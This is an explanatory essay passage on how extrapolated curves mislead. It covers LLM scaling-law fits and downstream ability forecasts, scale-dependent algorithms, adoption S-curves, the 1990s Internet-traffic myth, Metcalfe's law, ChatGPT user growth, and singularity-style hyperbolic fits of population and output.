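Over the thousandfold range of the ladder, the curves differ by less than 0.3 per cent. At 300 times the largest run, in the last row, they differ by only 1.4 per cent. But curve B needs half as much compute as curve A to reach a loss of 1.99, and an eighth as much to reach 1.90. Because the curves are so flat, a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. The same ladder can therefore give a good forecast of the next model's loss but a poor forecast of the compute needed to reach a target loss.

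Real ladders are also noisy. Each point usually comes from one run with a random starting state, and standard fits, like those in *Ambiguous Fits*, ignore the variation between runs.

Other choices in the fitting matter too. Margaret Li and colleagues surveyed 51 scaling-law papers in *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) and found wide variation in formulas, error measures and starting guesses. Most of the papers did not report enough detail for others to reproduce the fit. The popular method of fixing the compute, training models of several sizes and fitting a parabola to their losses is also biased. Czech and colleagues, cited by Mlodozeniec and Frei, found that the parabola's lowest point can be in the wrong place if α and β differ or if the sizes are not centred on the best one.

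### Formulas with couplings and bends

In Hoffmann's formula, doubling the data lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. Kaplan and colleagues had used a different formula, in which a shortage of parameters makes extra data less useful. *Skaling* (2026), by Videau and colleagues, combines the two:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1 this is Hoffmann's formula. If k is less than 1, extra data helps less when a model is short of parameters.

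The new exponent changes the values of α and β that fit the data, but not the formula for the best ratio of tokens to parameters. That ratio scales with compute C as C^((α−β)/(α+β)), so it stays constant only if α equals β. If α is 0.4 and β is 0.3, for example, it grows sevenfold for every millionfold increase in compute. Videau and colleagues found that the gap between the best ratios under their fit and Hoffmann's grows with compute, reaching 100-fold at the largest budgets.

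Ethan Caballero and colleagues allow the slope itself to change in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022). With one bend, their formula is:

y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

After subtracting the floor a, the slope on a log-log plot changes from −c₀ to −(c₀ + c₁) around x = d, and f sets how gradual the bend is. Each further bend adds three more constants. The formula can fit curves that no single power law fits, including some that rise before they fall. It is less helpful for forecasting, because data from well before a bend contain little information about where the bend will be. Extrapolating in a straight line still assumes that there is no bend ahead, even if the formula fits past bends better.

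### Forecasts of loss and forecasts of ability

Companies have still forecast the loss of large models very well. Shortly after GPT-4 began training, OpenAI forecast its final loss by fitting a power law with a floor to smaller models trained the same way, each with at most 1/10,000 of the compute. The forecast used no partial results from the GPT-4 run. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that the final loss, measured on a collection of the company's own code, fell almost exactly on the curve. This is strong evidence that loss under a fixed training recipe can follow one curve as compute grows 10,000-fold. But it is one success that a company chose to publish, and a close match in loss is weaker evidence about compute, as curves A and B show.

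The ladder in *Scaling laws that extrapolate 300x past the fit*, a more recent report by William Held and colleagues, is one of the four in which Mlodozeniec and Frei found rival fits that diverge at that same distance. Both findings can be true, because a curve can turn out to be right even if the data did not rule out the others.

Users care about what a model can do, which loss measures only indirectly. Suppose a task requires 20 correct tokens in a row. A model that gets each token right with probability 0.90 completes the task 12 per cent of the time. At 0.95 the figure is 36 per cent, and at 0.99 it is 82 per cent. A smooth fall in loss can therefore look like a sudden jump in ability. On a multiple-choice test, a model can also assign more probability to the right answer than before and still choose a wrong one, because the wrong answer's probability rose even more.

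OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's performance on a set of programming problems from models with up to 1,000 times less compute. The forecasts were nearly right for five of six groups of problems, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. The report also describes a test of reasoning about past decisions on which larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones. GPT-4 reversed that trend, although a line fitted to the earlier results would have predicted a further decline.

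Nicholas Lourie and colleagues looked for such failures systematically in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025). They reanalysed results on 46 tasks and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with falling loss on only 39 per cent of them. On other tasks, it got worse, jumped suddenly, reversed direction or showed no clear trend. Seemingly minor choices, such as which collection of text was used to measure the loss, could also change which of two training datasets appeared better.

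Jakub Krajewski and colleagues are more optimistic. They relate benchmark accuracy directly to training compute, without using loss, and keep the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed. They report that a simple power law for the logarithm of accuracy fits several popular benchmarks well. The two results don't contradict each other, because they concern different tasks and models. A developer can reasonably trust a forecast for a benchmark that has already improved smoothly over several model sizes, but has much less reason to trust one for a task that all the small models still fail. The tasks that small models fail are often the ones that matter most for safety.

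### Algorithms that change the slope

A scaling ladder holds the training recipe fixed, but laboratories keep changing it. An algorithm that saves the same percentage of compute at every scale shifts the whole line without changing its slope. Some improvements save a larger percentage as models grow, and these do change the slope.

The move from Kaplan's recipe to Hoffmann's is an example. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) assumes Hoffmann's formula is correct and calculates how much compute the newer recipe saves at each budget. The table shows a simplified version of this calculation. It assumes that both recipes give the same model size at 10^20 operations, and that above this budget model size grows as C^0.73 under Kaplan's recipe and follows the formula's optimum under Hoffmann's.

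| Compute | Model size, growing as C^0.73 | Best model size | Compute saved by the best size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 0.85 billion | 0.85 billion | None |
| 10^22 | 25 billion | 9 billion | 1.4 times |
| 10^24 | 710 billion | 96 billion | 3.8 times |
| 10^26 | 20 trillion | 1 trillion | 16 times |

A researcher who compared the recipes at small scale would see hardly any difference. With the older recipe, the slope of the loss above the floor flattens from −0.165 over the first two factors of ten to −0.122 over the last two, while the optimal recipe's slope stays at −0.178 throughout.

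More generally, if the loss above the floor falls as C^(−g) under an old algorithm and C^(−h) under a new one, the compute saving grows as C^(h/g − 1). Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a new network design saves 1.1 times the compute at 10^20 operations and 4 times at 10^25. A small difference in slope would be enough to produce this, such as −0.160 for the old design and −0.178 for the new one. Curves A and B differ by almost as much and are hard to tell apart on a ladder that spans a factor of 1,000, so a laboratory could easily reject a valuable algorithm after testing it only on small models.

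Scale-dependent algorithms also complicate estimates of how fast AI software improves. If an analyst compares an old recipe with a new one at today's largest budgets, part of the measured gain exists only because budgets have grown. Davidson asks what this means for a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without more hardware. If compute stopped growing, the gains that came from growing budgets would stop too, so past rates would overstate what software research alone could achieve.

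The size of this error depends on how companies measure progress. If they compare new algorithms with ones from a few months earlier, the error is small because budgets have had little time to grow. Davidson guesses that companies measure progress this way, concludes that the effect on the argument is probably minor, and calls on them to publish the data that would settle the question.

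## Adoption curves, Internet traffic and the value of networks

The early part of an S-curve contains almost no information about where the curve will level off. This makes the ceiling of an adoption curve even harder to estimate than the floor of a loss curve, which a scaling ladder often leaves uncertain.

### Estimating a ceiling from early data

The usual S-curve is the logistic:

S(t) = M/(1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

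M is the ceiling, α is the early growth rate, and t₀ is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling. The table shows two products that each start with 100,000 users and at first double every year. One levels off at 100 million users and the other at 1 billion.

| Year | Users in millions, ceiling 100 million | Users in millions, ceiling 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
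| 4 | 1.58 | 1.60 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| 8 | 20 | 25 |
| 10 | 51 | 93 |
| 12 | 80 | 291 |

After six years the two curves differ by only 6 per cent. A forecaster also has to estimate the growth rate, α, and a small change in that estimate can hide most of this difference. If the smaller product's α is 1.4 per cent higher, the curves stay within 3 per cent of each other for the whole six years.

Three equally spaced figures a, b and c are enough to calculate the ceiling of a perfect logistic:

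M = [b²·(a + c) − 2abc]/(b² − ac)

The formula gives the correct ceiling of 100 million from the smaller product's exact figures for years 2, 4 and 6. But if the year 6 figure is 5 per cent too high, b² is less than ac and the formula gives no ceiling. With figures for years 8, 10 and 12, the same error in the year 12 figure gives a ceiling of 112 million, which most planners could accept.

*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Debecker and Modis, 2021) estimates these uncertainties by fitting about 35,000 logistic curves to simulated data. Its rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to within 10 per cent, the error in the ceiling is below 20 per cent, with 90 per cent confidence. The error can be much smaller when the data cover more of the curve. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) fits a logistic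 to cumulative US oil production by traditional methods. The data cover 85 per cent of the curve, and the ceiling has a margin of error of 2.8 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

These margins assume that the curve is a logistic. The oil fit leaves out output from fracking, which took total US production past its 1970 peak in 2018. A logistic fitted in 2005 to total US production could have given a narrow margin around a ceiling that was far too low.

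Estimates of the ceiling also tend to be too low. Theodore Modis, who by 2007 had fitted at least 15,000 of these curves, warns in *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, that fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as possible. Noisier data make this worse. He advises forecasters to favour the fit with the highest ceiling.

A logistic curve can't start from zero, because it assumes that only existing users bring in new ones. The Bass model, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969, adds people who adopt on their own:

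dN/dt = (p + q·N/M)·(M − N)

N is the number of adopters so far, p is the rate at which people adopt unprompted, and q is the strength of imitation. With p = 0.03 and q = 0.4 a year, sales peak after six years, when 46 per cent of the eventual buyers have adopted. If p is zero, the model becomes the logistic.

The model's mechanism is believable, but it determines only the shape of the curve, not its height. Multiplying out the right-hand side gives pM + (q − p)·N − (q/M)·N². Early sales can be used to estimate the product pM but not p and M separately, so 3 million sales a year at launch could mean p = 0.03 and a market of 100 million, or p = 0.003 and a market of 1 billion. Only the last term distinguishes these cases, and it is tiny while N is small.

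### Doubling every 100 days

Ceilings matter less to someone who expects exponential growth to continue for years, as many telecommunications investors did in the late 1990s. *The Emerging Digital Economy* (Margherio, Henry and colleagues, April 1998), a US Commerce Department report, stated twice that Internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which means growing almost 13-fold a year. One passage credited UUNET, a large operator of Internet backbones (the main long-distance links). According to TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003), the reference for the other was a phone interview with someone at the market-research firm JD Power.

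Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T, later traced the UUNET figure further back, through a white paper from the software company Inktomi to UUNET's Mike O'Dell. Coluccio (2010) quotes Odlyzko's email about this on a network operators' mailing list, where members remembered O'Dell giving a doubling time of nine months.

In *Growth of the Internet*, Coffman and Odlyzko (2001) compiled traffic figures for US backbones. Those up to 1994 come from a government-funded network that measured its traffic well, and the later ones are estimates.

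| Period (December to December) | Traffic at end, terabytes a month | Growth over the period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–1994 | 16.3 | 16-fold | 12 months |
| 1994–1996 | 1,500 | 92-fold | 112 days |
| 1996–2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 13- to 23-fold | 11 to 13 months |

The claim was therefore close to the truth for the two years when the public discovered the Internet, but the Commerce Department repeated it after those years had ended. If traffic had kept doubling every 100 days from the end of 1996, it would have reached 37 million terabytes a month by the end of 2000, more than 1,000 times the actual amount. Coffman and Odlyzko similarly calculated that if traffic had doubled every three months from 1994, every American user would have needed to receive about 5 megabits per second, day and night. Odlyzko notes in *Internet growth* that most users at the time had modems with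 a maximum speed of 28 kilobits per second or less.

Part of the confusion came from mixing up traffic with capacity. O'Dell wrote at the end of 2000 that traffic was doubling each year while capacity was growing eightfold. On the link between the Swiss academic network and the United States, traffic grew by a steady 88 per cent a year from 1996 to 2001, and capacity by 165 per cent. A chart of capacity shows what network companies were buying, which partly reflected their belief that traffic was doubling every 100 days.

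Most engineers at the large networks knew by the late 1990s that the claim was false. In 2010 Odlyzko asked them why they had kept quiet, and Young (2010) reproduces his summary of their answers on the same mailing list. Some did not want to embarrass a colleague in front of outsiders, and the story also helped them win budgets. AT&T's Internet division had been telling customers that Internet traffic was growing tenfold a year. Its own traffic was growing about fourfold, so by that figure it was losing market share. When Odlyzko showed the staff that Internet traffic was only doubling each year, and that their share was rising, many seemed disappointed.

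Companies laid fibre based on such forecasts. According to Odlyzko's figures, which TaoSecurity quotes from *The Economist*, the amount of fibre in the ground grew fivefold in the four years from the start of 1998, and better equipment raised the capacity of each fibre 100-fold. Total capacity therefore grew 500-fold, while demand grew only fourfold.

Fourfold growth is consistent with Internet traffic doubling every year because the Internet was still a small part of total long-distance traffic. At the end of 1997 it used about 10 per cent of the bandwidth of US long-distance networks, while voice calls and companies' private data lines used about 45 per cent each. *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1998) reported that Internet traffic was growing by 100 per cent a year, while voice grew by about 10 per cent and private lines by about 40. At these rates, the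 total after four years is 0.10 × 16 + 0.45 × 1.46 + 0.45 × 3.84, or 4.0 times what it was. Investors who applied the 100-day figure to all long-distance traffic used a rate that was wrong even for the Internet and extended it to services that were growing more slowly.

Odlyzko estimated that unnecessary networks cost $150 billion in the United States and $50 billion elsewhere. Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* reported that only 5 per cent of the fibre in the ground was in use in June 2001. By July 2002 the industry had lost $2 trillion in stock value and more than 480,000 jobs in 18 months, according to a Senate Commerce Committee hearing published as *Financial Turmoil in the Telecommunications Marketplace* (2006). The traffic myth was only part of the cause, and senators at the hearing also pointed to accounting fraud and the Telecommunications Act of 1996.

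Coffman and Odlyzko proposed that Internet traffic naturally doubles every year, a rule they compared to Moore's law. They said it was not a law of nature, and Odlyzko conceded that it had even less of a technical basis than Moore's law.

### Metcalfe's law

During the boom, a second formula, Metcalfe's law, seemed to justify spending on growth before profits. It holds that the value of a network grows as the square of its number of users. Bob Metcalfe, a co-inventor of the Ethernet standard for linking computers, put it on a slide in about 1980, and the writer George Gilder named it after him in 1993.

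The argument is based on the number of possible pairs among n users, which is n(n − 1)/2, so 10 users make 45 pairs and 100 users make 4,950. If every pair is worth the same amount, value grows almost exactly as n², while the cost of the equipment grows only as n. If connecting a computer costs $100 and each pair is worth $2, the network is worth more than it costs once it has more than 101 users. Metcalfe recalls in *Metcalfe's Law Recurses Down the Long Tail of Social Networks* that the slide was meant to show this crossover, because he wanted customers to try networks above a "critical mass".

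Metcalfe's law counts the pairs of users correctly, but its assumption that every pair has the same value is doubtful, since most people will never contact most of the others. *A refutation of Metcalfe's Law* (Odlyzko and Tilly, 2005) proposes that a network's value grows as n·log(n) instead. Suppose each user's second most valuable contact is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. If the first contact is worth 1, the value of the network to one user is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is roughly ln n, and the value to all n users is roughly n·ln n. When a network grows from 1,000 users to a million, its value increases by a factor of a million under Metcalfe's law and 2,000 under n·ln n.

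On a log-log plot, n·ln n has a slope of 1 + 1/ln n, which is 1.07 at a million users and 1.05 at a billion. No plausible data set could distinguish this curve from a power law with a slope just above 1, or from proportionality to n.

Odlyzko and Tilly also argue from how networks behave. Suppose a network with 9 million users considers connecting to one with 1 million. Under Metcalfe's law both sides gain equally, because 9 million people each get 1 million new contacts and 1 million people each get 9 million. Networks of any size should then be eager to connect for free. Under n·ln n the smaller network gains 2.4 times as much as the larger one, which would explain why big Internet providers often charge small ones. Converge Digest (2006) reports that Odlyzko, Tilly and Bob Briscoe later blamed much of the gap between dot-com valuations and real value on the difference between the two formulas.

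In *Metcalfe's Law*, the essayist Gwern calls these arguments quite poor and says that the data contradict them. Large networks have other reasons to charge small ones, such as bargaining power, so the behaviour is weak evidence for a particular formula. Nobody derived the series 1, 1/2, 1/3 by measuring what contacts are worth to people, and Metcalfe did not measure the value of a pair either.

### Revenue in place of value

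The data Gwern has in mind are mostly company accounts. In 2013 Metcalfe fitted an S-curve to Facebook's monthly users from 2004 to 2013 and showed that the square of that curve, multiplied by a constant, closely followed the company's annual revenue. In 2015 Zhang, Liu and Xu did the same for Facebook and the Chinese company Tencent. With n as the number of users, they compared n, n·log(n), n² and 2^n, and n² fitted both companies best.

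Facebook's later results are a good test because Metcalfe could not have used them. The table uses the company's reported monthly users at the end of each year and its revenue for that year, including Instagram's.

| Period | Users multiplied by | Revenue predicted by n·ln n | Revenue predicted by n² | Actual revenue multiplied by | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2013 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 11.6 | 10.1 | 1.9 |
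| 2013–2020 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 5.2 | 10.9 | 2.9 |
| 2020–2023 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 4.9 |

Over the years that Metcalfe studied, the exponent was close to 2 and n·ln n fitted badly. The exponent later rose to almost 3 and then almost 5. Facebook kept earning more from each user, for example through advertising on phones, while user growth slowed. If the exponent measured the effect of network size, it should not have more than doubled.

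Two quantities that grow exponentially with time are related by a power law, whatever the connection between them, as in Sahal's derivation of Wright's law. From 2009 to 2013, Facebook's users grew by 36 per cent a year and its revenue by 78 per cent. Revenue therefore grew roughly as the number of users to the power 1.9, which is the ratio of the two continuous growth rates. The exponent would have been the same if all the revenue growth had come from advertisers moving their budgets online and the size of the network had made no difference.

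American mobile phones give a straighter line with a very different slope. Coffman and Odlyzko list 0.2 million subscribers and $352 million in revenue for 1985, and 97 million subscribers and $49 billion for 2000. The exponent is 0.8, and it stays between 0.76 and 0.84 in each of the three five-year periods. It is below 1 because prices fell. Annual revenue per subscriber dropped from $1,760 to $508, and customers kept the savings. The exponent therefore doesn't show that a phone becomes less valuable to each owner as more people get one. Revenue measures what companies charge, which can fall while the service becomes more useful.

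*Networks, Revenues and Enterprise Value*, a later study, finds that n² fits Facebook best and simple proportionality fits Netflix best. This difference is at least in the expected direction, because Netflix's subscribers watch films and do not contact each other. But Netflix mostly charges a monthly fee per subscriber, so its revenue would be roughly proportional to its number of users in any case.

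A better test would measure what users would pay when a network's size changes for a reason unrelated to time or pricing, such as two networks linking up overnight. Until someone runs such a test, the evidence supports the claim that many networks become more useful as they grow, but not any particular exponent.

### ChatGPT's users

The best-documented adoption curve in AI is the number of people who use ChatGPT each week, although OpenAI publishes only occasional round numbers. It rose from 100 million in November 2023 to 200 million in August 2024 (Willison, 2024). OpenAI's figures were 500 million for the end of March 2025 and 700 million for that August (quoted in Willison, 2025). The number reached 800 million in October 2025 (WeRSM, *ChatGPT hits 800 million weekly active users*) and 900 million in February 2026 (The Keyword, *ChatGPT hits 900 million weekly active users*). OpenAI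 announced that the number had passed 1 billion at the end of July (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026).

Neither a logistic nor a Bass curve can fit the whole history of ChatGPT's user growth, because in both curves percentage growth only slows. Newsio's *OpenAI's ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's annual growth *rose* from 2.5-fold to more than fourfold in the year to August 2025. The product changed a great deal over that time, and a formula with a fixed ceiling and growth rate can't account for those changes.

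OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion users by the end of 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). The target was reasonable at the time. Users had been increasing by almost 50 million a month since March, and extending that linear trend gives about 940 million in December. Growth then fell to about 20 million a month.

The table draws four curves through the figures for October 2025 and July 2026 and compares them with the 900 million announced in between.

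| Curve | February 2026 | July 2027 | July 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 891 million | 1.31 billion | 3.0 billion |
| Straight line | 897 million | 1.24 billion | 2.0 billion |
| Logistic, ceiling 1.5 billion | 899 million | 1.20 billion | 1.45 billion |
| Logistic, ceiling 1.1 billion | 918 million | 1.08 billion | 1.1 billion |

All four come within about 2 per cent of the February figure, and a milestone that a company rounds and announces when it suits is too imprecise to distinguish between them. The faster growth before October counts against the exponential but does little to separate the other three. Small changes in the February figure also greatly change the ceiling given by the three-point formula. The announcements came about five months apart, and treating the gaps as equal gives a ceiling of 1.8 billion. With 920 million in February it would be 1.1 billion, and with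 895 million it would be 9.6 billion, more than the population of the world.

Growth can slow at this size while the ceiling is still far off. Facebook took eight and a half years to reach a billion users, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*, and later passed 3 billion. ChatGPT's curve also shows only part of AI adoption. The Express Tribune attributes the slowdown to competition, so some of the users ChatGPT did not gain may be using another company's chatbot.

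Revenue is even less informative so far. Search Engine Land reports that OpenAI has revenue of $2 billion a month and 900 million weekly users, or about $27 per user per year. One pair of numbers isn't enough to estimate an exponent. A longer series would give the ratio of two growth rates, as it did for Facebook, and the company can change that ratio by itself. The Keyword reports that OpenAI has started testing advertisements in the free version of ChatGPT. If they succeed, revenue will rise faster than the number of users, and a log-log plot of the two will get steeper even if ChatGPT is no more useful to anyone.

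## Fits that name a date: population, speed and the countdown to a singularity

S-curves level off, and even an exponential, which has no ceiling, is finite on every date. Some forecasters have fitted a curve that grows faster still and reaches infinity at a particular moment, which mathematicians call a singularity:

x = C/(t₀ − t)^k

This is hyperbolic growth, a power law in the time left before the end date t₀. When k = 1, each doubling takes half the time left. With 64 years to go, x doubles in 32 years, then in 16, then in 8, so infinitely many doublings fit into 64 years.

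On a log-log plot of x against the time left, the curve is a straight line with slope −k. But the analyst must choose t₀ before drawing the plot, and will naturally pick the value that makes the line straightest. The table shows how much freedom this choice gives. It uses the rounded world populations in MakeMeChart's *World Population Growth*: 1.00 billion in 1800, 1.65 billion in 1900 and 2.52 billion in 1950. Each curve passes exactly through the 1800 and 1950 figures, so only the 1900 figure tests the fit.

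| End date | Exponent k | Population in 1900 on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.85 | 1.64 billion |
| 2050 | 1.01 | 1.67 billion |
| 2100 | 1.33 | 1.72 billion |
| None (exponential) | – | 1.85 billion |

The exponential is off by 12 per cent, so the growth rate did rise. But all three hyperbolas fit to within about 4 per cent, with end dates up to 73 years apart. Older data hardly help narrow down the end date, because moving it from 2027 to 2050 changes the time left from the year 800 by less than 2 per cent, far less than the uncertainty in any estimate of population at that time.

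### The doomsday equation

In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a paper in *Science* entitled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They started from a mechanism. Crowded animals compete for food, so their numbers grow more slowly as they multiply. People can communicate and work together against nature, so a larger human population might grow *faster*. The paper made the growth rate proportional to N^(1/k), where N is the population:

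dN/dt = a₀·N^(1 + 1/k)

When k = 1, the reciprocal 1/N falls by the same amount every year. It therefore reaches zero on some date, when N becomes infinite.

A least-squares fit to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, gave this formula:

N = 1.79 × 10^11/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

The typical deviation was about 7 per cent. The date 2026.87 falls in mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, quoted in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), calls the exact day a joke and points out that von Foerster's paper gave a margin of 5.5 years either way. That margin assumes that the formula is right.

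The next table compares the formula with what happened, using mid-year values. Populations from 2000 onwards come from FRED's *Population, Total for World*, and growth rates for those years are calculated from the same series.

| Year | Population, formula | Population, actual | Annual growth, formula | Annual growth, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 1.9% | 1.8% |
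| 1990 | 5.1 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| 2010 | 11.2 billion | 7.0 billion | 6.0% | 1.2% |
| 2020 | 28.6 billion | 7.9 billion | 16% | 0.9% |

Between 1975 and 1990 the formula's error shrank from 11 to 4 per cent, so anyone who checked only the population would have thought the formula was more accurate than ever. Umpleby's list of responses to the paper includes a 1987 follow-up in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". That title was accurate, since population fell behind the forecasts only around 1993, according to Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026).

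The mechanism had failed long before that. According to Statistics Times' *World population*, the growth rate peaked at 2.28 per cent in 1963. By 1990 there were about two thirds more people, so the growth rate should have risen by the same proportion, but it had fallen by almost a quarter. The formula still looked good because population grew faster than the formula predicted until the mid-1970s and more slowly afterwards, and the early surplus took almost two decades to disappear.

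A total such as population changes slowly and includes past growth, so it can stay close to a curve for decades after the process behind the curve has changed. Testing the growth rate is stricter, and in this case it was also more direct, because the mechanism concerned the growth rate.

#### Moving the date

Because the end date is a fitted constant, a defender can also keep the formula by choosing a later date. *Hominid evolution* (2010) still reported no clearly observable deviation from this type of formula, but it preferred a later end date than von Foerster's 1960 version, which by then overestimated the population by 60 per cent.

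Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, recommends plotting 1/N, the inverse of population, against the ordinary date. Simple hyperbolic growth appears as a straight line sloping down to zero, so the analyst can read the end date off the plot instead of choosing it beforehand to define the axis. Data from 1700 to 2000 lie close to a line that reaches zero in 2030, but the points after 2000 bend away from it.

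Yakovenko replaces the singularity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, but this date is no more reliable than the old one. Population Matters' *World population* gives the United Nations projection for July 2026 as about 8.30 billion, already above the predicted peak, although Yakovenko fitted the curve to World Bank figures, which are slightly lower.

Von Foerster did not expect an infinite population. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, recalls discussing the paper with him and describes it as a tongue-in-cheek argument for doing something about population growth. Cohen's complaint that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children is true of the formula but not of the whole paper, which ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat" to hold the population steady and estimates that this would require halving the birth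 rate. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, as Mapping Ignorance notes, but the population is still growing, partly because people live longer.

### Speed without limit

Forecasters of the 1950s and 1960s drew similar curves for the top speed of vehicles. The record had passed from trains to aeroplanes to rockets, so these were envelope curves of the kind Ayres later defended. Chuck Yeager flew at about 1,130 kilometres an hour in 1947, and Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth at about 27,400 in 1961. An exponential through those two points doubles every three years and reaches the speed of light in about 2007.

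In "Science Fiction Is Too Conservative", a 1961 article in the magazine *Analog*, the American rocket engineer and writer G. Harry Stine extended a steepening speed curve and concluded that people would travel at almost infinite speed by 1982. The method had apparently worked once before. By later accounts, US Air Force researchers drew a curve in 1953 that pointed to orbital speeds within about four years, and Sputnik went into orbit in 1957.

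The Apollo 10 astronauts reached 39,897 kilometres an hour on their way back from the Moon in May 1969, and crews have hardly gone faster since. Airliners cruise at about the same speed as the Boeing 707 did in 1958. The uncrewed Parker Solar Probe reached about 690,000 kilometres an hour in 2024, less than 0.1 per cent of the speed of light, mostly by falling towards the Sun.

Physics explains the Apollo figure better than the curve does. Anything that falls to Earth from the distance of the Moon arrives at about 11 kilometres a second, or roughly 40,000 kilometres an hour, so returning from the Moon determined the record speed. Going much faster requires a much heavier rocket because the rocket has to carry its own fuel. With a good chemical engine, whose exhaust leaves at 4.4 kilometres a second, each extra 10 kilometres a second multiplies the launch weight by almost ten. Engineers knew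 the formula for this well before 1961, and it implies that speed grows only with the logarithm of the rocket's size.

### Kurzweil's countdown

*The Singularity Is Near* (2005), by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, includes a chart called "Countdown to Singularity" that covers events from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how long it took until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic. The points fall close to a straight line across billions of years, which Kurzweil reads as evidence that evolution and technology form a single accelerating process.

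A list of events can produce that line without any acceleration, if its compiler includes more events from the recent past:

1. Let T be the number of years before the present, and suppose that the number of listed events per year falls as 1/T. The list then has as many events from 100 to 1,000 years ago as from 1 million to 10 million years ago.
2. The typical gap between events is the inverse of their density, so it is proportional to T.
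3. The logarithm of the gap is therefore log T plus a constant, which is a line with a slope of 1.

With three events for each factor of ten, for example, the list has events 1,000, 464, 215 and 100 years ago. The gaps are 536, 249 and 115 years, and each is 54 per cent of the time from the earlier event to the present. Equally important events may have occurred at a constant rate, with the compiler leaving out most of the old ones because less evidence of them survives or they matter less to modern readers.

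The axes also force every point to lie on or below the diagonal, whatever the data, because the next event on the list has already happened and the gap before it can't be longer than T.

The writer Kevin Kelly pointed out in 2006 that such a countdown ends at the present whenever someone draws it. A scholar in 1500 could have listed the Flood, the founding of Rome, the Crusades and the printing press, and concluded that history was about to reach its climax. The chart therefore can't be the source of Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045, which he took from a separate extrapolation of how much computing a dollar buys.

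The forecaster Theodore Modis had collected many of the milestone lists that Kurzweil used. In "The Singularity Myth" (2006), he objected that the lists were not independent and argued that an S-curve fits the milestones as well as an exponential does. The pace of change on his S-curve had already peaked around the end of the twentieth century, so future milestones would come further apart.

In his book, Kurzweil responded to the charge of picking convenient events by plotting fifteen lists of events, from sources that included the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and all fifteen plots sloped the same way. He responded to the S-curve objection by arguing that each technology does level off, but that a new one then takes over.

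The fifteen lists are good evidence that Kurzweil did not choose the events to suit himself, but they do not rebut the 1/T argument, because every compiler was looking back from about the same date. A better check would use encyclopaedias from 1800 or 1900. Their events should still converge on the twenty-first century if the acceleration is real, but on the year of publication if it arises because compilers remember recent events better. The reply about S-curves depends, as any envelope does, on successor technologies arriving in time to continue the trend.

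### Has the economy been accelerating for 10,000 years?

Economic output is a firmer basis for such claims than a list of milestones, because economists can at least try to measure it. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) found that estimates of world output from the year 1 to 1973 lie almost perfectly on a hyperbola with k = 2. An exponent of 2 makes sense if population grows as 1/(t₀ − t) and output per person rises in proportion to population, but the fitted curve reaches infinity in 2005.

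Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette had given a more careful account of the mathematics in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*. They started from the logistic curve, whose ceiling K is here the number of people that the environment can support. If inventions raise K fast enough as the population p grows, the ceiling keeps moving away and the equation becomes:

dp/dt = r·p^(1 + δ)

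For any δ above zero, the solution reaches infinity at a finite time, with k = 1/δ. They also described a case in which the population stays finite at the end date and only its growth rate becomes infinite.

Johansen and Sornette estimated the end date for both population and economic indices as 2052, give or take ten years. Because nothing real becomes infinite, they interpreted this date as the time of an abrupt change to a new pattern of growth, and they took the slowdown in population growth since about 1970 as the start of that change. This interpretation is more sensible than a literal doomsday but harder to refute, because both further acceleration and a slowdown would agree with it. The date is also only loosely determined. Yakovenko notes that they tried end dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 for population and obtained exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14.

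David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) added chance to the equation. Earlier fits treated each departure from the curve as a measurement error that had no effect on later years. In Roodman's model, a plague or an invention changes the economy's size, and growth continues from there. The model therefore gives a range of possible futures instead of one curve. When he fitted it to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE, the median date for output to reach infinity was 2047. Roodman took the infinity as a sign that the model left something out, such as natural resources, and did not present the date as a forecast. He also noted that recent growth had been slower than the model predicted.

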